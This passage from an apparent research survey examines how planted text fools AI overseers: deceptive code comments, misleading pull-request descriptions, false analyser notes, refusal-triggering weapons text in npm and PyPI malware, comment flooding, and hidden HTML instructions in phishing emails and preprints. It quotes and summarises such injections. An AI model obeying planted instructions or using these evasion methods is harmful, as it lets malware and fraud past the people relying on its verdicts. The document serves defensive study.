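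Those nine cases point to a weakness in the experiment. If a reviewer flags vulnerable and fixed code almost equally often, many of its correct detections are luck, and a cue that suppresses them reduces its real ability to find vulnerabilities by less than the drop in recall suggests. With neutral wording, even Claude Sonnet 4.6, which did better than most, flagged 73% of the vulnerable functions and 63% of the fixed ones.

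A standard correction for guessing gives a rough idea of how many detections were genuine. Suppose that a model recognises a share *k* of the flaws and flags everything else at its false positive rate *F*. Its recall *R* is then *k* + (1 − *k*)*F*, which gives

*k* = (*R* − *F*) / (1 − *F*)

For Claude Sonnet 4.6, *k* is about 26%. For LLaMA 4 it is about 5%, which would mean the model recognised about 20 flaws and got the rest of its 397 detections by luck.

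That estimate is probably too harsh. A fixed function often differs from the vulnerable one by only a few lines, so it is about the hardest harmless code a reviewer could face. Some fixed functions also contain other flaws. *When AI Agrees Too Much* reports a manual check of 240 alarms that six models raised on fixed files. A quarter of the alarms pointed to a different, real bug.

The same study offers more direct evidence about luck, because two researchers compared the models' explanations with the actual fixes. With neutral wording, the six models caught between 68% and 97% of 247 vulnerable files, but between 46% and 71% of those detections named the wrong problem. The researchers then told the models that the code was free of a particular type of vulnerability. The share of vulnerable files that Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught fell from 97% to 76%, while the share of its detections that named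 the real flaw rose from 42% to 59%. Together, these figures mean that it correctly diagnosed about 41% of the files before the reassurance and 44% after. Claude Opus 4.5 went from 52% to 55%. In both models, the reassurance seems to have removed mainly lucky detections.

GPT-4o-mini, an older model, fared much worse, falling from 240 detections to nine. It correctly explained eight of the nine, but it must have lost many genuine detections. Even an alarm raised for the wrong reason has some value, because a person who investigates it may find the real flaw nearby. The recall gaps in Shahriar and colleagues' study are therefore good evidence that surrounding text changes verdicts, but weaker evidence of how many flaws it hides that a model would otherwise have recognised.

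### Comments inside the code

An experiment published four months earlier had a more reassuring result. In *LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think*, Thornton (2026) wrote 100 short programs in Python, JavaScript and Java, each with one known vulnerability, and varied only the comments, which are notes to human readers that don't affect how a program runs. The eight versions had no comments, accurate comments, neutral comments or one of several kinds of deceptive comments, including false claims of an earlier security review.

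The main comparison was between bare code and code with comments meant to suppress detection. Across eight models, the comments changed the share of missed flaws by between −5 and +4 percentage points, and none of the changes was statistically significant (smallest *p* = 0.22). The choice of model mattered far more than the comments did. In bare code, the five commercial models found 89% to 96% of the flaws, while the three open models found 53% to 72%.

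Three kinds of more elaborate deception did no better: invented sign-offs by named reviewers, dilution with long, accurate comments on harmless parts of the program, and false technical arguments that cited real standards. Thornton tried these only on the first 30 programs, which turned out to be easy. Without comments, the commercial models found 98% of the flaws in these programs, compared with about 90% in the rest, so the tests provide little evidence about how dilution would affect the detection of a subtle flaw.

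Three models appear in both Thornton's study and Shahriar and colleagues', which allows a closer comparison. The table shows the change in recall, in percentage points, relative to neutral wording or bare code.

| | Prompt says an earlier scan found the code safe (C and C++) | Deceptive comments in the code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0 | −1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −3 | 0 |
| LLaMA 3.3 | −24 | −1 |

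The results roughly agree for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro but conflict for LLaMA 3.3, partly because of the programming language. On Shahriar and colleagues' Python functions, LLaMA 3.3's recall with neutral wording was 71%, almost the same as the 72% in Thornton's study, and the safe scan result lowered recall by 10 points instead of 24.

Sample size accounts for some of the rest. LLaMA 3.3 caught 12 flaws only when the code had no comments and 11 only when it did. With 23 changed verdicts among 100 programs, the 95% interval for the effect of adding comments runs from about 8 percentage points fewer misses to 10 points more, so a 10-point drop in detection is at the edge of what Thornton's data can rule out.

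The interval is narrower for the commercial models, whose verdicts changed less often, but the test could still have failed to detect a small effect. Thornton estimates that it had about an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point rise in misses at the 10% significance level, which looks optimistic. If a comment hides each flaw with a probability of 5% and never reveals one, a test with 100 programs has about a 56% chance of reaching that level. Thornton also ran each combination only once. Shahriar and colleagues used 435 to 1,242 vulnerable functions per language, so they could detect smaller changes.

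The position of the cue may matter more than statistical power. In Shahriar and colleagues' main experiments, the claim about the author or the scan was in the request, next to the instruction to review the code, so a model would have good reason to treat it as information from the operator. Thornton's comments were inside the submitted program, beside the lines that contradicted them. Some also named the flaw they denied, which may have drawn the reviewer's attention to it. Thornton considers this explanation and finds the evidence inconclusive.

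The studies also differed in their code. Thornton's programs were mostly 15 to 60 lines long and written to contain one clear flaw, while Shahriar and colleagues took theirs from real projects. If cues mainly change verdicts that were already close, they should have little effect on Thornton's programs, where nine out of ten flaws are obvious to the model.

Thornton's study also lacks harmless programs. If the comments had made a model suspicious of everything, it would have kept its recall but raised more false alarms, and the results would have looked like resistance to the comments. The results are best read as evidence that false comments rarely hide a plain flaw from a capable reviewer.

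Deployed review tools also resisted simple claims. *When AI Agrees Too Much* resubmitted 33 known vulnerabilities that projects had already fixed to private copies of two reviewers, Claude Code and CodeRabbit. It tried every combination of three stock claims, such as an appeal to an expert's authority, in 264 tests. Only one submission did better than the same change with a plain description, and the reviewer rejected it in all five repeat runs. In another case, Claude Code approved a change under most descriptions but rejected it when the description claimed a protection that the code was removing. Stock phrases are a weak attack, however, and text tailored to the reviewer was far more successful in the same study.

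### Descriptions that the reviewer can't check

Programmers usually propose a change as a pull request, which contains the changed code, a title and a description. In *SEVRA-BENCH*, Melo, Fogliato and colleagues (2026) studied which kinds of false description get a dangerous change approved. They reversed 150 real security fixes, so that each change put a known vulnerability back. They then had language models write 15 misleading descriptions for each change, which made 2,250 pull requests.

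The reviewers were eight agents that could read the repository, search the code and look at its history before approving or rejecting the request. Their instructions said nothing about security. To save money and focus on difficult cases, Melo and colleagues first ran two cheap models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4-nano, and kept only the 1,062 requests that at least one of them approved.

On these requests, agents built on Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and GLM-5 rejected roughly 70% or more for every kind of description. The other five were less consistent. Some rejected fewer than 35% when the description cited an earlier approval or a requirement from other software. They rejected about half when the description presented the change as a security improvement.

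The successful descriptions made claims that the agent could not check. For example, a claim that the team had already agreed to the change refers to a discussion outside the repository. If a description claims that the change came with new tests, the agent can easily see that there are none, and GPT-5.4-nano often rejected requests because the tests were missing.

The same explanation fits one form of dilution in the study, where the description listed around ten harmless edits that didn't exist and mentioned the dangerous one in passing. Most agents noticed that the description didn't match the code, although Grok Code Fast rejected only 15% of these requests. Real harmless edits would have matched the description, so the result doesn't show that agents can spot a dangerous edit among real harmless ones.

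Claims that the agent could have checked with some effort fell between the extremes. One example was the claim that a deleted safeguard was redundant because another part of the program did the same job. Agents often restated the claim and approved the change without looking for the other safeguard. Kimi K2.5 was especially prone to this.

Appeals to emotion had opposite effects on different models. Grok Code Fast rejected 10% of the requests that described customers suffering from an outage, while DeepSeek V4-Flash reasoned at greater length and rejected 80%.

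The two cheap models' low scores are partly a product of how the cases were selected, since every request in the scored set had already got past at least one of them. Both models had rejected the other 1,188 requests, so each rejected at least 53% of the full set. The benchmark also contains no harmless pull requests, so an agent that rejected everything would get a perfect score. And because all 15 descriptions were misleading, the results rank the deceptions but don't show how much any of them lowered rejection compared with an honest or empty description.

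Melo and colleagues also compared verdicts on identical code. GLM-5 approved some changes because of a supposed earlier approval, but rejected more than 80% of them under other descriptions. In one case it objected that a change removed critical security features, then accepted the same code as a correct cleanup. The 80% figure is less informative than it looks, because GLM-5 rejected most requests under every description and each agent reviewed each request only once. A change that it approved once by chance would usually have been rejected on another attempt, whatever the description said. The differences in rejection rates between kinds of description are better evidence of steering.

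The agents didn't always understand the danger when they rejected the code. When the flaw was using memory after the program had released it, Claude Opus 4.7 gave a security reason for rejection in only 30% of cases and GPT-5.5 in 20%. They often found the programming error without connecting it to an attack. Claude was the only agent that regularly recognised the deception, describing the request as manipulative in about a quarter of its reviews.

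### Reports from an analysis tool

Reviewers often read reports from static analysis tools, which examine code without running it. These reports make claims about specific lines, so a model can check them against the code. *Trusting the Tool* studies what happens when the claims are false, using 916 pairs of vulnerable and fixed C and C++ functions, 11 model configurations and 16,572 reviews.

The researchers built their own analyser to know whether each note was true. For every risky operation in a function, such as reading from a list at a calculated position, the notes listed the safety checks that the code performed and those it lacked. They then created two kinds of false note. For false assurances, they marked the missing check in a vulnerable function as present and cited a line that did not contain it. For false alarms, they marked the check that programmers had added to a fixed function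 as missing. For comparison, the model also reviewed each function with true notes about the same operations.

False assurances often led models to miss vulnerabilities. DeepSeek's deepseek-chat found 75% of the vulnerable functions with true notes and 64% with false assurances. GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 each dropped 19 percentage points, the most in the study. False alarms did not significantly reduce accuracy in any configuration, and sometimes improved it. With false alarms, deepseek-chat correctly cleared 79% of the fixed functions, up from 67% with true notes. Its answers suggest this was because, when told that a check was missing, it went to the line, found the check and became more confident that the function was safe.

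This result complicates the idea that surrounding text only changes a model's willingness to flag. To test that idea, the study measures how far each kind of false note moves verdicts towards its own claim:

assurance shift = P(safe | false assurance) − P(safe | true notes), for vulnerable functions

alarm shift = P(vulnerable | false alarm) − P(vulnerable | true notes), for fixed functions

In seven models that the researchers had not used to develop the measure, false assurances moved verdicts towards "safe" by 11 points on average, while false alarms moved them 6 points away from "vulnerable", the opposite of what the alarms claimed. The mean difference was 16 points after rounding, with a 95% interval from 10 to 24. A change in willingness alone would suggest that models follow assurances and alarms equally, which would make the two shifts about the same.

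The conflict with Shahriar and colleagues' findings is smaller than it first appears. Their models were told only that a scan had found the whole function vulnerable, with no line or reason given. The models had nothing definite to check, and most raised more alarms on harmless code. Models can disprove a false alarm about a particular line, and those given such alarms often did.

False assurances about particular lines can also be disproved, but the models tried less often. By a conservative count, deepseek-chat disputed the notes in 80% of its answers to false alarms and 28% of its answers to false assurances. When asked in a separate request to check each claim against the code, it refuted 79% of the false alarms and 76% of the false assurances. Showing that a check is absent may still be somewhat harder than finding one that exists. Among 57 pairs with both kinds of false note, the model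 refuted every false alarm in 48 functions and every false assurance in 36.

The pattern had exceptions. Kimi K2.6 flagged nearly everything, and neither kind of note changed its verdicts much. Alibaba's qwen-plus seemed immune in the main test, where it lost 1 point to false assurances, but it lost 11 on 141 other vulnerable functions. On three separate sets of functions, deepseek-chat lost 11, 9 and 6 points, and only the first loss was statistically significant by itself. Pooled over 290 functions, its loss was 8 points and clearly distinguishable from chance. An operator therefore can't conclude from one test of this size that a model is safe from false assurances.

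The notes in this study were described as the output of an exact analysis, which gives them more authority than a contributor's own claim would have. An outsider who can only paste supposed scan results into a description may have less influence. But true notes brought little benefit to offset the risk. Giving deepseek-chat every true note the analyser produced raised its accuracy by about 2 points, a gain too small to distinguish from zero.

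## What have attackers planted for AI malware scanners, and did it work?

Programmers build much of their software from packages that strangers publish. Anyone can upload a package to npm, the main public registry for JavaScript, or PyPI, its Python counterpart, so security companies scan new uploads for malware. Many now use language models to do it, and attackers have responded by planting text for those models to read. Some of it describes the code as safe, some is meant to make the model refuse to continue, and some surrounds the code with a large amount of other text. In *Ignore all instructions and read this blog*, Fetterman (2026) calls such techniques AI-analysis evasion.

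There is little evidence that any of this has worked outside tests. But researchers can describe only the samples that somebody caught, so the public record would leave out any package that planted text had helped get past every scanner.

### Claims that the code is safe

An early example is a Windows program that someone in the Netherlands uploaded to VirusTotal, a file-scanning site, in June 2025. Its author had added text telling any language model to drop its task and report that it had found no malware. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) tested the code on two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-4.1, and neither followed the instruction. Both continued their analysis. The program looked like an unfinished experiment because it displayed the data it collected instead of sending it anywhere, and the researchers could only guess why its author had added the text.

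In December 2025, Koi Security reported a clearly malicious npm package that imitated a popular tool for checking code style. When installed, it copied settings from the developer's machine, which often include passwords and access keys, and sent them to the attacker. The attacker had also put a sentence in the code saying that it was legitimate and tested. The program never used the variable that held this sentence, so it could only have been meant for a person or tool reading the code. Because the sentence was in a variable, stripping out comments before a scan would not have removed it.

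Koi doesn't know whether the sentence worked on any tool. The package had nearly 17,000 downloads when Koi wrote about it, and The Hacker News put the figure at 18,988. But it could have kept spreading even if the sentence had no effect on any language model. OpenSSF Package Analysis, a project that looks for malicious open-source packages, had flagged an earlier version in February 2024, and npm left the package up. The vulnerability databases listed only that version, so developers who installed a later one saw no warning.

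The sentence may even have hurt the attacker, because Koi trains its scanner to look for attempts at manipulation, and this one set off the alert. Koi sells that scanner, though, and other companies' tools may not react the same way.

### Text meant to make the model refuse

In June 2026, attackers tried to stop AI scanners from reaching a verdict, rather than change the verdict. AI developers train their models to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with weapons, and some add a separate guardrail that blocks such material. *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away* (Cohen, 2026) describes how attackers exploited these safeguards in a sample of Shai-Hulud, a worm that spreads through npm packages. The file opened with plain English text that looked like a request about classified weapons documents and didn't claim that the file was safe. The malicious code came after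 this text, scrambled so that it became readable only when the program ran.

The Hades branch of the same campaign put similar text in Python packages, including some that medical researchers use. Socket's *Mini Shai-Hulud, Miasma, and Hades Worms Target Bioinformatics and MCP Developers* describes a long comment that combined fake system instructions with material likely to trigger a refusal. The material was about nuclear and biological weapons, according to Schneier's *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (2026). The comment did not affect how the malware ran.

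Socket, a security company, thought the comment could confuse a model, make it refuse or lead it to classify the file too early. Socket expected this only in weak systems that feed the start of a file to a language model without clearly marking the text as untrusted. Conventional methods, such as searching for known patterns or watching what the code does, still worked.

Socket counted 471 affected package versions across npm and PyPI, and SC Media gave a total of 473 since 1 June. These counts measure how far the campaign spread, but not whether the comment helped. The attackers also published malicious versions of established packages, which can reach many users without fooling an AI scanner.

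Socket's own AI scanner recognised one of the malicious packages, but that package contained only a loader that searched the computer for the main file. The comment was in the main file, so the detection doesn't show whether the comment would have worked on the scanner.

ESET's *GuardBreaker* describes a later comment of this kind. Markovic's *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware* (2026) reports that the hackers put a fake request about a nuclear weapon inside a malicious script. BugsToday's *Russian Malware Is Trying to Attack Your AI Security Analyst* (2026) notes that public reports identify no model or security product that the comment got past.

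A variation appeared in a backdoor for Apple computers. *macOS Backdoor Uses Prompt Injection to Evade AI Triage* (Mascellino, 2026) links the backdoor to North Korea and credits SentinelLabs, a security research group, with discovering it. The backdoor's developers wanted AI analysis tools to show errors, according to *This macOS malware can avoid AI analysis with gaslighting prompts* (Fadilpašić, 2026). Like a refusal, an error could help the attacker by leaving the scanner without a usable verdict.

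### When a refusal counts as "nothing found"

Tests at the security company JFrog suggest that the refusal method can work on some setups. Cohen, a researcher there, gave the Shai-Hulud file to several models in four common setups: chatbots, an API (the interface that other programs use), Claude Code and a local machine. A guardrail blocked Claude's analysis in every setup. A guardrail also blocked Gemini's analysis through the API, but Gemini caught the malware in the chatbot. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and a local copy of Qwen read the whole file and reported both the planted text and the malicious code.

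Cohen could watch some of the blocked answers as the model wrote them. In those cases, the model had already noted the suspicious code and the planted text, and was on its way to a correct finding, when the guardrail replaced its answer with a refusal. This contradicts Cohen's own suggestion that the trick keeps every line of the file from being read.

Cohen concludes from these results that the guardrail made the difference, rather than the model's ability. The two Gemini results support this, although a chatbot and an API can differ in other ways, such as the company's added instructions. The bigger weakness is that Cohen used the same file every time. Malware itself can also trigger guardrails, so some of the blocks might have happened without the weapons text. Testing the file with and without that text would have settled this. Cohen also expects the results to change as companies adjust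 their guardrails.

The harm from a refusal, like that from any missing verdict, depends on what the surrounding program does next. Suppose a scanner checks 10,000 packages a month, of which 20 are malicious, and it normally catches 90% of the malicious ones. Attackers add refusal text to 10 of the 20, and the scanner refuses to judge any of those 10. It also refuses to judge five harmless packages. It catches nine of the other 10 malicious packages.

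If the program counts a refusal as "nothing found", 11 of the 20 malicious packages get through, and recall falls to 45%. If it holds refused packages for another check, 15 packages need that check and only one malicious package gets through without it. The model's answers are the same in both cases, so the serious fault is in the program's rule for handling refusals, which the operator can change without retraining the model.

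Cohen and BugsToday both recommend holding files that a scanner refuses to analyze. A second check on those files doesn't have to involve a language model. For instance, the Shai-Hulud package was supposed to contain only type definitions, which describe data and have nothing to run, yet it launched a script on installation. A simple rule can catch that. Attackers could waste reviewers' time by uploading harmless packages with the same text, but an automatic second check would limit the time lost.

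### Flooding the scanner with text

On 16 June 2026, Socket reported an npm package that seemed to combine all of these ideas. According to Plushcap's *June 2026 Summaries* (2026), its enormous main file hid the executable code among fake instructions, repetitive comments and material likely to trigger refusals. The aim was apparently to confuse the model and use up its limit on how much text it could read. Socket thought the package might be a protest or trolling, so it is better evidence of what people are trying than of what works.

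Cloudflare's threat researchers had found something similar three months earlier, in March 2026. Cloudflare's customers can run small programs, called Workers, on its network, and the company uses language models to help find abusive ones. The script the researchers found contained thousands of lines of repeated notices to AI reviewers, in several languages. It was part of a wave of programs that used Cloudflare's network to relay other internet traffic.

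The researchers first tested such notices on code extracts of about 2,000 tokens, with the false safety claims in one block at the top. Across 2,700 model calls, the claims mostly backfired, because many of the cheaper models took them as a sign of malice. The researchers then ran a second, larger experiment, because real reviewers see whole files and attackers sometimes scatter their comments.

Cloudflare's *Adversarial deception* (2026) reports on that experiment, which used 100 scripts known to be malicious or abusive. The researchers inserted from one to more than 1,000 comments, in several languages, at random points in each script. Four fast, cheap models and three flagship models, all unnamed, then judged the scripts over 18,400 calls. That is about 26 calls per script for each model to cover all the languages and numbers of comments. Since every script was harmful, Cloudflare's detection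 rates are recall.

| | Recall |
|---|---|
| Average without planted comments | 67.3% |
| Comments made up less than 1% of the file | 53.3% |
| Comments made up more than 25% of the file | 99% |
| Files under 500KB | near 100% |
| Files over 3MB | 12–18% |

The models reacted very differently to the comments. One cheap model caught 90% of the original scripts but only 67% after the researchers added up to 20 comments. Another caught 91% with 1,000 comments, apparently because it treated the repetition as a sign of fraud. A third became less likely to flag the scripts no matter how many comments there were. One flagship model barely reacted to a few comments, but with 1,000 it caught 76% of the scripts, up from 67%.

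The language of the notices also affected the results, especially with 1,000 comments. Notices in Russian raised one cheap model's recall by 14 percentage points. Two of the flagship models were more suspicious of Chinese and Arabic notices than of English ones, while Estonian notices made some models less suspicious.

With so many comments, two of the flagship models also began to return garbled answers or refusals. Cloudflare excluded malformed answers when it calculated the 53.3% and 99% figures, so the 99% is a share of the usable answers and may overstate the protection in a real system.

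### Comments or file size?

The fall to 53.3% and the rise to 99% look like strong evidence that a few false assurances work and a great many backfire. But the share of a file that consists of comments depends on the size of the original script as well as on the number of comments:

share = *nc* / (*nc* + *s*)

where *n* is the number of comments, *c* is the length of each and *s* is the size of the original script. Suppose each comment takes up 200 bytes, or about 200 characters. The groups then select scripts by size:

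| Comments added | Below 1% only if the script is larger than | Above 25% only if the script is smaller than |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20KB | 0.6KB |
| 20 | about 400KB | 12KB |
| 1,000 | about 20MB | 600KB |

So nearly all the scripts in the group above 25% must be small, and models caught almost every script under 500KB. The 99% may be due more to the scripts' size than to the comments triggering detection.

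The group below 1% leaves out many of the smallest scripts, which could affect recall. In a hypothetical collection of small scripts, which the models always catch, and large scripts, of which they catch 15%, overall recall would be about 67% if 39% of the scripts were large and about 53% if 55% were. That change in the mix would produce Cloudflare's whole drop even if the comments did nothing. The real collection also included medium-sized scripts, so this example shows only that the mix of sizes could explain the drop.

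A paired test avoids this problem. Cloudflare ran some, and the results are less dramatic. Within one group of similarly sized files, adding 20 comments raised average recall by 4.9 points. The best evidence that false assurances can work is the cheap model's fall from 90% to 67%. It judged the same 100 scripts each time, and 20 short comments add too little text to hide much. The 23-point drop is also too large to attribute to chance, even allowing for Cloudflare having singled out the most vulnerable of seven models.

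The experiment also had no harmless scripts, so, as with the pull-request benchmark, a model with high recall may just flag more of everything. That may be true of the cheap model that caught 90%. The other six averaged about 64%, if the 67.3% average weights all seven equally.

The results for planted comments have the same uncertainty. Suppose the models flagged 10% of harmless scripts without planted comments and 5% with them. A fall in recall from 67.3% to 53.3% would then leave discrimination (*d*′) unchanged. From the same 10% baseline, a rise in recall to 99% would also leave *d*′ unchanged if the models flagged about 72% of harmless scripts containing the same comments. Few honest programmers write such notices, so this suspicion might cause few false alarms in practice. But some do write comments for AI tools, and we can't tell from the experiment how often a model would mistake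 those for an attack.

### Does volume hide more than persuasion?

Cloudflare's researchers conclude that large amounts of surrounding code hide malicious code better than comments with false assurances do. The gap in recall between small and large files is much bigger than any effect they report for the comments. In large files, a few malicious lines often sat among thousands of lines of ordinary library code. The researchers argue that this dilutes the model's attention, as you would expect from the competition for attention weight.

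However, they chose how many comments to add to each script but not how large the scripts were. Large scripts may differ from small ones in other ways that make them harder to judge. A short script that relays internet traffic may be easy to recognise, but a full web application that secretly sends a visitor's details to a Telegram account could be harder to catch at any length, because legitimate applications also send data to outside services.

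The models also couldn't always read the whole file. Their input limits ranged from 376KB to 2.8MB, and the researchers had to shorten 47 of the 100 scripts to fit. Files over 3MB, the group with the lowest recall, were too large for any of the seven models to read in full. A model with a 2.8MB limit can read at most 70% of a 4MB script, and one with a 376KB limit can read about 9%.

The missing text is unlikely to explain all the failures. If the malicious lines can be anywhere in a 4MB file, the models with the highest limits should still receive them more often than not, unless the shortening tended to remove them. The researchers also say that models missed malicious code that fitted entirely within their limits. Those misses are better evidence of dilution, though the scripts may have been harder for other reasons.

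The malicious code gets through either way, but the operator needs to know which explanation is right because the remedies differ. A scanner that cuts files short can read them in several parts instead. That may not be enough if the model receives the malicious lines but overlooks them, and the operator may then need to separate the standard library code from the programmer's own, as Cloudflare recommends. Blocking all large files isn't realistic, because honest developers also bundle libraries into theirs.

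The comparison also put persuasion at a disadvantage, because the comments were stock notices that a script had inserted. Cloudflare acknowledges that a real attacker's text might be subtler. In code review, stock phrases were also weak, while text tailored to the reviewer worked far better.

The study is good evidence that these seven models often miss malicious code in very large files, but weaker evidence that the added volume causes the misses. It doesn't establish that volume generally hides more malicious code than persuasion does. A direct test would add increasing amounts of harmless library code, within the models' limits, to small malicious scripts that the models already catch, and do the same to a matching set of harmless scripts.

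## What is known about inboxes, shared documents and social networks?

In an inbox, a pile of documents or a social network, the overseer often has to choose which of many items a person sees first, whereas a malware scanner usually judges one file at a time. Planted content can therefore do damage just by moving an item up or down a list. Security companies have collected real emails that carry text written for AI models, and researchers have measured how hidden instructions affect AI reviews of scientific papers, but for social networks there is mostly argument rather than evidence.

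| | Who can write there | What an overseer produces | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inboxes | Anyone who knows the address | A safety verdict, a summary or a list of priorities | Many real attacks with no measured effect, and a small controlled test of summaries |
| Documents | Authors, applicants and invited collaborators | A score, a ranking or a written review | Real hidden instructions in papers, and controlled tests of AI reviews |
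| Social networks | Anyone who can open an account, or many accounts | A digest, or a list of posts to check | Tests of AI judges that were told what a majority thinks |

### False summaries and false priorities

An email assistant acts as an overseer when it summarises or ranks messages, and as an agent when it answers or forwards them. Attackers have written text to target it in both roles.

Emails use HTML, the formatting language of web pages, which lets a sender include text that the mail program never displays. The model receives this hidden text if its email tool forwards the raw message, but not if the tool extracts only the displayed words. Arntz (2026) points out in *Phishing emails are baiting your AI assistant* that the same email can therefore be harmless to one assistant but not to another.

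In October 2026, the security company Barracuda described a phishing campaign that used this gap. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the sample looked like internal mail and came from a public-sector domain, which helped it past filters that rely on the sender's reputation. The recipient saw a password-protected attachment and its password. Hidden text tried to make an AI assistant describe the email as legitimate or urgent, so that a recipient who had ignored it might go back to it.

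Another of Barracuda's examples was an invoice with a hidden instruction to add a false item, a change to a supplier's payment details, to the reader's priorities. Arntz explains that this appeals to attackers because the employee receives the fraudulent request as a recommendation from their own assistant. Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was, and neither account reports that any assistant produced the false summary.

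In a controlled test of the same idea, *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run*, Gibney built a simple email summariser on Claude Haiku 4.5 and gave it two emails that looked almost identical on screen. One contained 472 characters of hidden text in addition to 537 visible characters. Gibney fixed the criteria in advance and ran each email ten times.

| Summary contains | Clean email | Email with hidden text |
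|---|---|---|
| The false invoice amount | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| The false date and time | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| The person named in the visible email | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| The deadline in the visible email | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

The last two rows are the clearest case of attention steering. The name and the deadline were still in the text the model received, but it left them out every time. None of the summaries mentioned the hidden notice, so a reader had no reason to open the original. The false amount was more than five times the real one.

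The ten-out-of-ten result is closer to one observation than to ten, because Gibney set the model to its least random setting, at which repeated runs tend to give nearly the same answer. The test also covered only one email and one small model. The summariser had no protection, since it joined the headers and the body into a single string under a one-line instruction, which Gibney calls the most vulnerable way to build such a system. The test shows that a summary can fail completely and silently, but it doesn't measure how often this happens with commercial assistants.

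Researchers have also misled commercial assistants in demonstrations. IT Brew's *In summary* (2025) describes how a bug-finder put a false security alert into Google Gemini's email summaries. *AI Email Summaries Create a New Phishing Attack Surface* (Underhill, 2026) reports that Permiso, a security company, got similar alerts into Microsoft Copilot's summaries.

On 22 October 2026, the email security company Sublime Security saw a campaign that sent false invoices for about $88,000 to financial controllers. Trent (2026), in *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox*, explains that hidden text in the email asked an agent to forward the message to what looked like the accounts department. When Sublime tried the email on several models, some never mentioned the hidden text, some included it in their summary, and some recognised the attack and advised reporting it. Trent does not say how many models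 responded in each way. Although the attack targeted an agent's actions, the results are relevant to overseers because summarising messages is part of their work.

Results for agents don't necessarily apply to overseers. *AgentPhishing* (2026), a benchmark for email agents, measures how well an agent detects phishing separately from how often it complies by clicking a link, giving away information or drafting an unsafe reply. A low compliance rate is a good result for an agent, but it doesn't show where the same model would rank the phishing email in a list of things to read.

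*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (2025) describes a procedure in which security analysts review only the emails that an AI agent judges malicious. Planted text that gets the agent to judge an email harmless therefore keeps analysts from reviewing it.

### Hidden text for phishing filters

Sublime Security's *Shut down prompt injection attacks targeting AI email agents and tools* distinguishes text meant to make an agent do something from text meant to change a malicious verdict to a harmless one. According to Sublime, the second kind is much more common, and most of it contains no instructions.

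Bertiger and Wescott of Sublime give two examples from spring 2026. A fake cloud-storage warning contained the small print of a real sportswear newsletter, and a fake health insurance notice contained a scene from a romance novel. In both emails the borrowed text was almost invisible to a person. They call this prompt injection, but it is dilution, because the text gives the model no orders. The attacker hopes the borrowed text will make the email resemble newsletters that a filter normally lets through. Explicit commands to the model make up less than 1% of what they see.

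Bertiger and Wescott acknowledge that whether dilution works depends on what other evidence the filter has. For example, a filter might add up points for suspicious wording, an unfamiliar sender and a bad link, and flag any email with 5 points or more. An ordinary phishing email might score 4 for wording, 3 for the sender and 3 for the link, a total of 10. Hidden newsletter text that cuts the wording score to 1 lowers the total to 7, so the filter still flags the email. If the attacker instead writes from a hijacked business account and disguises the link better, the sender adds no points and the link adds 2. This email would score 6 and be flagged without the hidden text, but the same text lowers the total to 3, so the filter lets it through.

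Sublime's filter caught both examples. Wescott later told IT Brew, "We did not see it work", although a few dozen distinct cases had turned up that week. According to the OECD's *Over One Million Phishing Emails Evade AI Security via Text Salting* (2026), a machine-written incident summary, Barracuda found over a million phishing emails padded with hidden harmless text. That count only measures how often attackers try, so it doesn't support the summary's conclusion that AI defences are failing.

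Some attackers give AI scanners direct orders. SC Media's *Malicious email with prompt injection targets AI-based scanners* describes a false invoice from September 2025 with hidden text that told any language model to classify it as benign, surrounded by irrelevant remarks in several languages. *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection* (Scholten and Filar, 2026) describes a more elaborate phishing campaign from 2026. Its emails contained a hidden passage that imitated browser data and then an AI assistant describing its own rules. Scholten and Filar think the attackers wanted the scanner to mistake this passage for its own reasoning. The rest of the message was an unrelated customer-support conversation. The hidden passage was one of the main reasons Sublime's system flagged the emails.

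Cloudflare saw the same backfire in its malware tests, and it also happened to an even larger email campaign. From February to May 2026, Microsoft (2026) tracked phishing emails that contained invisible characters best known from prompt injection research. Microsoft's engineers had written a search for these characters to find hidden instructions to AI. Matches jumped from about 21,000 emails on 8 February to more than 1.3 million the next day. But the emails Microsoft sampled contained no such instructions. The attackers had put single invisible characters inside words such as "funding" so that a filter looking for the whole word would miss it.

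Counting emails with invisible characters would therefore greatly overstate the number of attempts to steer AI models. The characters are also so rare in ordinary mail that they make a message suspicious. Microsoft reports that protections that didn't depend on the characters, such as checks on the sender's reputation and the links, flagged over 99% of the messages.

That figure covers the whole system, so it doesn't show whether the split words fooled the part that reads the text. The closest thing to a paired test comes from ActiveCampaign, the marketing service that the attackers used to send the emails. The company told Microsoft that its moderation system gives the same verdicts to messages with and without the invisible characters, but it published no numbers.

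As with malware, the record covers only attacks that somebody caught, and here nearly all of it comes from companies that sell email filters. Independent tests exist for a related problem, the websites that phishing emails link to. In *Clouding the Mirror*, Koide, Nakano and Chiba (2026) planted text in phishing pages and found that even leading models remained vulnerable, both in the laboratory and on real phishing sites. Some of the text claimed that the page was a training exercise, and some tried to make the model refuse or to spoil the format of its answer. They also note that attackers are limited by the need to keep the page convincing to human victims. Hidden text does this easily, which may be why it is so popular.

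### Instructions hidden in research papers

Fewer people can write to a document than to an inbox, but they often have more at stake in what the overseer concludes. A job applicant writes the CV that a screening model scores. Barracuda's examples include a CV with a hidden instruction to give it the top mark, although Mascellino reports no effect. There is better evidence for scientific papers, which scientists write and AI models increasingly help to review.

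In July 2025, the newspaper Nikkei Asia found hidden instructions in 17 preprints, which are papers published before peer review. The lead authors came from 14 institutions in eight countries. The instructions were one to three sentences long, in white or tiny type, and most told an AI reviewer to be positive or to leave out weaknesses. The story broke in the same weeks as the Gemini demonstration, and TechSpot's *Google Gemini vulnerable to a stupidly easy prompt injection attack* noted the resemblance. One author defended the practice as a trap for lazy reviewers who break the rules by handing their work to a model. But an instruction to write something absurd would catch those reviewers just as well, whereas an instruction to praise the paper also benefits its author when nobody notices.

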